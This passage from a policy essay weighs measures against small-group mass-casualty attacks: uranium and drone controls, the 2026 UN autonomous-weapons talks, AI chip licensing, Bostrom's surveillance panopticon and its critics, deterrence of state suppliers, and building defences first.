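The most encouraging evidence comes from the collapse of the Soviet Union, which left large amounts of uranium poorly guarded. The United States helped to secure it through the Nunn–Lugar programme. It also agreed to buy 500 tonnes of uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, about 18,000 times the amount that international inspectors consider might be enough for a bomb. Russia diluted the uranium into fuel for American power stations and delivered the last of it in 2013. Nobody can prove that this work prevented a terrorist bomb,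 but a thief could not make one from the diluted uranium without enriching it again, and the fuel was useful in any case.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections cost around €150 million a year, roughly the price of 40 Patriot missiles. Their biggest gap is that nuclear-armed states, which own nearly all of the world's highly enriched uranium, don't let the agency inspect their military stocks.

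Drones have almost none of the features that make these controls work:

| | Highly enriched uranium | Drones and their parts |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few governments and the companies they license | Many factories, plus workshops and hobbyists |
| Civilian uses | Some research reactors and makers of medical isotopes | Filming, farming, surveying, rescue, sport |
| Amount that matters | About 25 kilograms of uranium-235 | Probably thousands of drones |
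| Knowledge of stocks | Inspectors can weigh and seal them | Nobody knows how many exist |
| Substitutes | Plutonium, which is also controlled | Similar parts from many other suppliers |

Bostrom says restricting access is a great way to deal with some threats, but useless when the ingredients are already everywhere. Drones are closer to the second case, since killing a thousand people might take 4,000 drones, which is 0.04 per cent of the number Ukraine says it makes in a year.

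However, because attackers would need large numbers of drones, the authorities could ignore ordinary customers and concentrate on the few who want thousands. This is one advantage over nuclear controls, which have to prevent even a single large theft.

### Watching for large orders

Russell proposes something like this to prevent large stockpiles of autonomous weapons. He cites as precedents the American limits on how much uranium a person may own and the international checks that keep industrial chemicals out of weapons. Drone makers would have to know who their customers are, and intelligence agencies would look for people collecting parts in bulk or setting up assembly lines.

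Checking large orders needn't cost much. If a country had 10,000 of them a year and each took five hours to investigate, the work would occupy about 30 full-time staff. Even 300 staff would be affordable. Getting sellers in other countries to cooperate is harder, and it matters because a group can buy from wherever the checks are weakest.

Russell also wants makers to build in hardware switches that can disable a drone and geofencing software that keeps it out of certain areas. In 2017, DJI used geofencing to block flights over parts of Iraq and Syria where Islamic State was using DJI drones. But in January 2025 the company stopped enforcing no-fly zones in the United States and began showing pilots a warning instead. Geofencing therefore lasts only as long as the maker keeps it or the law requires it, and no maker can impose it on people who assemble their own drones.

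Another drawback of a switch that disables drones remotely is that whoever controls it could ground a fire service's drones as easily as a terrorist's. A Chinese manufacturer with that control over an American fire service's drones would pose a risk similar to those that have led the United States to restrict foreign drones.

### Drone rules in late 2026

The drone rules now in force mainly deal with air safety, spying and trade, and they help against mass harm only incidentally.

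Identification is the most useful measure for the police. Under the American Remote ID rule, most drones must broadcast their identity and location, which Drone U's *New FAA Regulations* compares to a digital licence plate. The United States began enforcing the rule in March 2024, and the European Union introduced a similar requirement that January. An attacker has no reason to obey, but when everyone else does, the police can quickly rule out careless hobbyists and concentrate on any drone that isn't broadcasting. The drawback is that pilots lose some privacy.

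The United States is about to loosen its limits on drone flights. With few exceptions, somebody on the ground must be able to see the drone, which heavily restricts its range, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed making longer flights routine, with government security checks on some of the operators' staff, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026) reports that the FAA sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* expects large benefits for emergency services, farming, deliveries and the inspection of pipelines and power lines. Keeping the old limit would give up these benefits and do little to stop someone already planning a murder.

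The strictest new American rules restrict drones by where they are made. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List, which stops new models from getting the authorisation they need to enter the country. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) says the ban formally applies to every foreign country, but that most people think China is the target. The FCC soon exempted toy drones, drones the military had cleared, and those with enough American content. Companies may still import and sell models authorised before the ban.

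In July 2026 the FCC proposed ending imports and sales of already authorised equipment from nine companies, though owners could keep flying what they had, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *FCC moves to ban LiDAR-equipped foreign drones from US* reports that another proposal, aimed at "military-grade" foreign drones, could also affect the swarms used in light shows. This second proposal is closer to Russell's concern about the number of drones.

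These rules may protect the United States from spying and from dependence on a rival. They do much less against small groups, which can use American drones, older Chinese ones or drones already in the country. Steptoe's *FCC adds drones to the Covered List* notes that drones are the only category on the list that explicitly includes components. Including components could make home assembly more expensive, but it also raises costs for American companies that build interceptors.

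Export rules cover the most powerful drones best. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among 35 governments, restricts sales of large long-range models but not hobby drones. China introduced export licences for some drones and parts in September 2023. A year later it barred exporters from selling any civilian drone they knew was for military or terrorist use. These rules haven't stopped Russia from getting drones and parts, so they are unlikely to stop a small group.

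### The United Nations talks

Russell argues that stopping small groups from building autonomous weapons makes little sense if arms companies can sell them the finished product. He therefore wants a treaty that bans governments from making, using or transferring such weapons. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

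A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and states will then decide whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary standards, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it.

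*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened overnight. By about 2 a.m., the draft left open whether the result would be binding, though it still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., those words had been removed and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". Løvold favours a treaty and thinks its supporters will now have to pursue one elsewhere.

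After the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, willing governments negotiated a ban outside it in 1997. More than 160 countries joined, and the legal trade in these mines almost stopped. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out, several European countries have recently withdrawn, and armed groups have made many mines themselves. A drone treaty would probably have a similar effect. It could reduce the supply of well-tested weapons that states give to groups they back or that thieves steal, but do little about anything a group could build at home. Governments that joined would also give up weapons that their enemies might keep.

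### Restricting what favours attackers

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a general rule for technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses. Under this rule, technologies that help defenders more than attackers should spread widely, while governments should restrict those that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

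Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can deter one another because each has something to lose, but terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do. They reject the view that wide access to AI would protect everyone by making defenders stronger too. A new disease can spread before anyone has found a cure. In software, defenders have to deal with every weakness, because an attacker needs to find only one. Yet power and water companies may leave known weaknesses in place for years because they can't easily switch their systems off to repair them.

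The paper therefore recommends that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that named the chips and the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. The chips could also estimate their location from signal delays and stop working in the wrong country. The paper also recommends protecting the parameters of dangerous models from theft and training models to refuse harmful requests. It aims only for security that can keep out terrorists, because the measures needed to stop the best foreign spies would drive away many of the researchers that American companies rely on.

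Chips share some of the features that make uranium easier to control, since few companies can make the best ones and inspectors can count them. But chips have far more legitimate users, so controls on them would affect many more people. Such controls also work for only a limited time, because the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling. The paper credits export controls with helping to make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare. This is plausible, but hardly anyone may have tried to cause one, and those who did often lacked the skill.

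The rule is harder to apply to drones. A single drone can't cause a catastrophe, though a huge autonomous swarm might. In Ukraine, the advantage moved back and forth between drones and interceptors within months. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more drones because its armed forces need them. Their rule is probably more useful for particular software, such as a program that finds and attacks people, than for drones in general.

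### Preventive policing and total surveillance

Bostrom thinks none of these measures would work against a weapon as easy to make as his imagined glass-and-battery bomb. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the penalty. In today's population, that would be over 8,000 people.

Bostrom also doubts that persuading people not to want mass destruction would help much. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number could be anything from one to a million, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing people would prevent devastation only if the number needed lay between the old total and the new one. That range spans about 0.3 of the six powers of ten, so the chance of devastation would fall by about 5 percentage points. Bostrom himself estimates a reduction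 of 5 to 10 per cent.

Reducing the number of willing attackers helps much more against ordinary acts of mass harm. If each attacker might kill a thousand people, halving their number halves the expected number of attacks. Programmes that draw people away from violent movements could therefore do a lot of good even if they couldn't save a vulnerable world.

Bostrom thinks that in the extreme case, governments would have to watch people closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing an attack. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system blurs intimate images, and other people and programs monitor the officials for abuse.

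He estimates that if this cost $140 a year per person, the whole world could have it for less than 1 per cent of global output. At today's population, that is more than $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks it might save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

The greater harm would be to innocent people. Suppose 800 people in the world are planning mass murder, and the system identifies all of them but wrongly flags one other person in a thousand. It would flag 8 million innocent people, or 10,000 for every real plotter. Officials could probably look into that many cases, but they couldn't justify arresting everyone flagged. Bostrom mentions that governments without full surveillance might adopt a harsher policy of locking up anybody with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. At that threshold, up to 99 of every 100 prisoners would never have made an attempt.

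Bostrom doesn't claim that the world should build any of this now. He writes that he will say almost nothing about the drawbacks, partly because people already know them well, but that a full assessment would have to include them.

### Hanson's reply

In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson argues that anyone who looks for new reasons to want stronger governance should look just as hard for new ways it could go wrong. A global surveillance system might stop a city-destroying bomb, but it might also allow a tyranny that nobody could overthrow, and frightened voters are likely to think more about the bomb. Hanson compares this to the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law". He adds that governments respond particularly badly to extreme scenarios, citing the reaction to early fears about nanotechnology.

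Hanson also doubts that the danger is growing. Many people in the technology industry say that small groups can do more and more damage, but he had yet to see a data series showing this for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or hacking. He later added two supporting comments. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. In 2018 Anders Sandberg reported that he had found no strong trend in the damage small actors cause, and that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon have about the same killing power per dollar on a standard index.

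Kelly's claim seems too strong. In 2003 a single arsonist killed 192 people on the underground railway in Daegu, South Korea. Fire is an ancient weapon, but one person's power to kill with it can grow as people crowd into new places such as underground trains. Hanson's demand for data is fair, though, and the record of printed guns and drones mostly supports him. His demand is a much better reply to people who say the trend is already visible than to Bostrom, who worries about an invention that might arrive without any prior trend.

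Hanson is open to some stronger governance, but he wants to improve institutions first so that people can get its benefits with fewer of its dangers. This seems sensible, particularly since people have already used the fear of small groups to justify concentrating power.

### Could surveillance protect freedom?

Nielsen also dislikes Bostrom's panopticon and suspects that there are other solutions. But he thinks it is worth asking whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plots while leaving people at least as free as they are now. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, some of which could be mathematical, while others would have to be practical safeguards.

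Nielsen notes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet technology companies seem to have done much less harm with what they know. Understanding why might help in designing a better system. He also points out that most surveillance agencies have little outside oversight, face no real competition and rarely share their work with organisations that have different motives. He finds this encouraging, because it means nobody has tried some of the obvious improvements.

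Part of the answer to Nielsen's puzzle is probably that Apple can't arrest anyone and its customers can leave. A government system would lack both protections. He also describes surveillance as a natural monopoly, which is hard to reconcile with his hope for more competition. Dividing the work of surveillance might help. One organisation could collect encrypted data, a second could write the rules for searching it, and a court could hold the key. But a determined government might still get all three to give way.

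Narrow searches are more promising. Radiation detectors at ports check cargo for nuclear material and reveal almost nothing else about its owner. They aren't perfect, but they would be very hard to use against a political opponent. Similar searches work well only when the dangerous thing is rare and distinctive. Drones are neither, so a system that could spot somebody preparing to misuse one would have to collect a lot of information about what people do at home.

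### Deterring the states that supply weapons

A government can often do more about the supplier of a weapon than about the person who uses it. Deterrence works if the supplier expects punishment to cost more than the weapon is worth to it:

chance of being identified × cost of punishment > benefit from supplying the weapon

If arming a group is worth $1 billion to a government and the punishment would cost it $20 billion, even a 10 per cent chance of being identified makes this a bad deal, because the expected cost is $2 billion. The punishment for supplying a nuclear weapon could be the end of the regime, and laboratories can often learn something about where nuclear material came from. This probably helps explain why no government is known to have given a terrorist group a nuclear bomb.

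Punishment can work, but slowly, as it did with Libya. Libyan agents were blamed for the 1988 bombing of a flight over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people on the plane and on the ground. After years of United Nations sanctions, Libya handed over two suspects in 1999, accepted responsibility in 2003 and agreed to pay the victims' families up to $2.7 billion.

Deterrence has worked much worse for drones. Iran has kept supplying the Houthis and Hezbollah despite decades of sanctions, presumably because it values their help and each shipment is too small to start a war over. Commercial parts make a drone's origin easier to deny. Carrying out a threat can also be expensive. After the Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden in 2001, the United States fought in Afghanistan for 20 years at a cost of roughly $2 trillion.

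None of this works on an individual with no government behind him. He has no territory to bomb or trade to cut off, and he may expect to die in the attack. Bostrom points out that even certain capture wouldn't deter everyone in the apocalyptic residual. But criminal penalties can still discourage accomplices and suppliers who want to keep living normal lives.

### Building the defences first

Bostrom also recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies down and speeding protective ones up. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything, because defences could arrive sooner relative to the weapons they protect against. Suppose a new weapon arrives eight years before the defence against it, and the chance of a successful attack in the meantime is 1 per cent a year. The chance of at least one successful attack during those eight years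 is about 7.7 per cent. Cutting the gap to four years reduces it to about 3.9 per cent.

He gives researchers blunt advice, including "don't work on laser isotope separation", the technology behind the newly licensed enrichment plant in Kentucky. He would rather they worked on detecting disease outbreaks or secret weapons programmes. He admits that the principle is hard to apply and offers no lasting solution if attack still has the advantage once the technologies for attack and defence are both mature. Delaying a technology also delays its benefits, though for laser enrichment the loss to electricity customers would probably be small.

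Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related idea in 2023 called "d/acc". The "acc" means accelerating technology, and the "d" stands for several things, including defensive and decentralised. Buterin wants protection good enough that people don't need a powerful authority to keep them safe. Examples include cleaner indoor air, software with fewer weaknesses, and local sources of power that keep working when the grid fails. This avoids the main danger of Bostrom's panopticon because it doesn't require surveillance.

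The weak point of both proposals is who will pay. Nielsen notes that safety is often a public good: people benefit whether or not they have paid for it, so markets supply too little. He thinks neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved this problem. He suggests new financial instruments or a tax on companies whose products create danger, though he recognises that the same products can greatly benefit everyone else.

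Many technologies can be used for both attack and defence. Ukraine's interceptor drones use much the same motors, cameras and software as the drones they chase. Restricting the parts would hinder defenders as well as attackers, and attackers could learn from improvements to the interceptors.

Sturdier infrastructure and spare equipment can limit the damage from an attack. Saudi Arabia restored its oil production within weeks of the 2019 attack on Abqaiq, helped by stored oil and spare capacity. Ukraine has built concrete shelters around important electrical transformers. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that transformers can take years to replace, so keeping spares would also help. If a spare costs $5 million and would prevent a loss of $200 million, it is worth buying when the chance of needing it is above 2.5 per cent. That chance includes damage from storms and accidents as well as attacks.

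People can also learn to protect themselves. Greenwood says aid organisations often refuse to advise civilians about drones because they fear giving bad advice. That fear has some basis, as new designs have several times made sound advice dangerous. But Greenwood thinks organisations should hire specialists to follow the technology constantly and keep the guidance up to date. This would cost a few salaries, which is modest, at least in places where operators already hunt civilians with drones.

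### If the danger proves small

Some of these measures would be worth having even if no small group ever tried to kill a thousand people.

| Measure | Main cost | Value if the danger is small |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding and diluting highly enriched uranium | Modest public spending | Makes it harder for states to cheat, and prevents accidents |
| Spare equipment and emergency care | Money | Faster recovery from storms, fires and ordinary attacks |
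| Checks on very large drone orders | A small staff and some delays | Helps to catch suppliers of cartels and armies under sanctions |
| Controls on AI chips | Lost sales and closer monitoring of owners | Depends on how much rival states' AI matters |
| Interceptors throughout a city | About $67 million a year for crews, plus equipment | Little, unless a war starts |
| Watching everyone | Over $1.1 trillion a year, privacy and a risk of tyranny | Less ordinary crime, if governments don't abuse it |

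The first three measures are good value on almost any estimate of the danger. City-wide interceptors make sense only where the threat is already serious, though protecting a few stadiums and power stations would cost much less. Universal surveillance would be justified only if a technology were very dangerous and people could trust their government with such power indefinitely.

Mass surveillance would also be hard to undo, because the government could use it to watch the people who want to take that power away. By contrast, a city can sell its interceptors if it turns out not to need them. The difficulty of ending surveillance is a strong reason to wait for better evidence before building such a system.

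Bostrom answers that waiting could be fatal, because in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the invention does. That would be true of an easy bomb whose design anyone could copy from the internet in a day. Laser enrichment and quadcopters have developed more slowly, and governments have had time to see both coming. Nobody has built a commercial laser enrichment plant in the seventeen years since Acton warned about the technology, and armed groups have had about ten years to experiment with quadcopters. Governments may get much less warning of a program that lets one person fly a thousand drones, because software spreads fast. But that person would still have to buy the drones, so a check on large orders could help.
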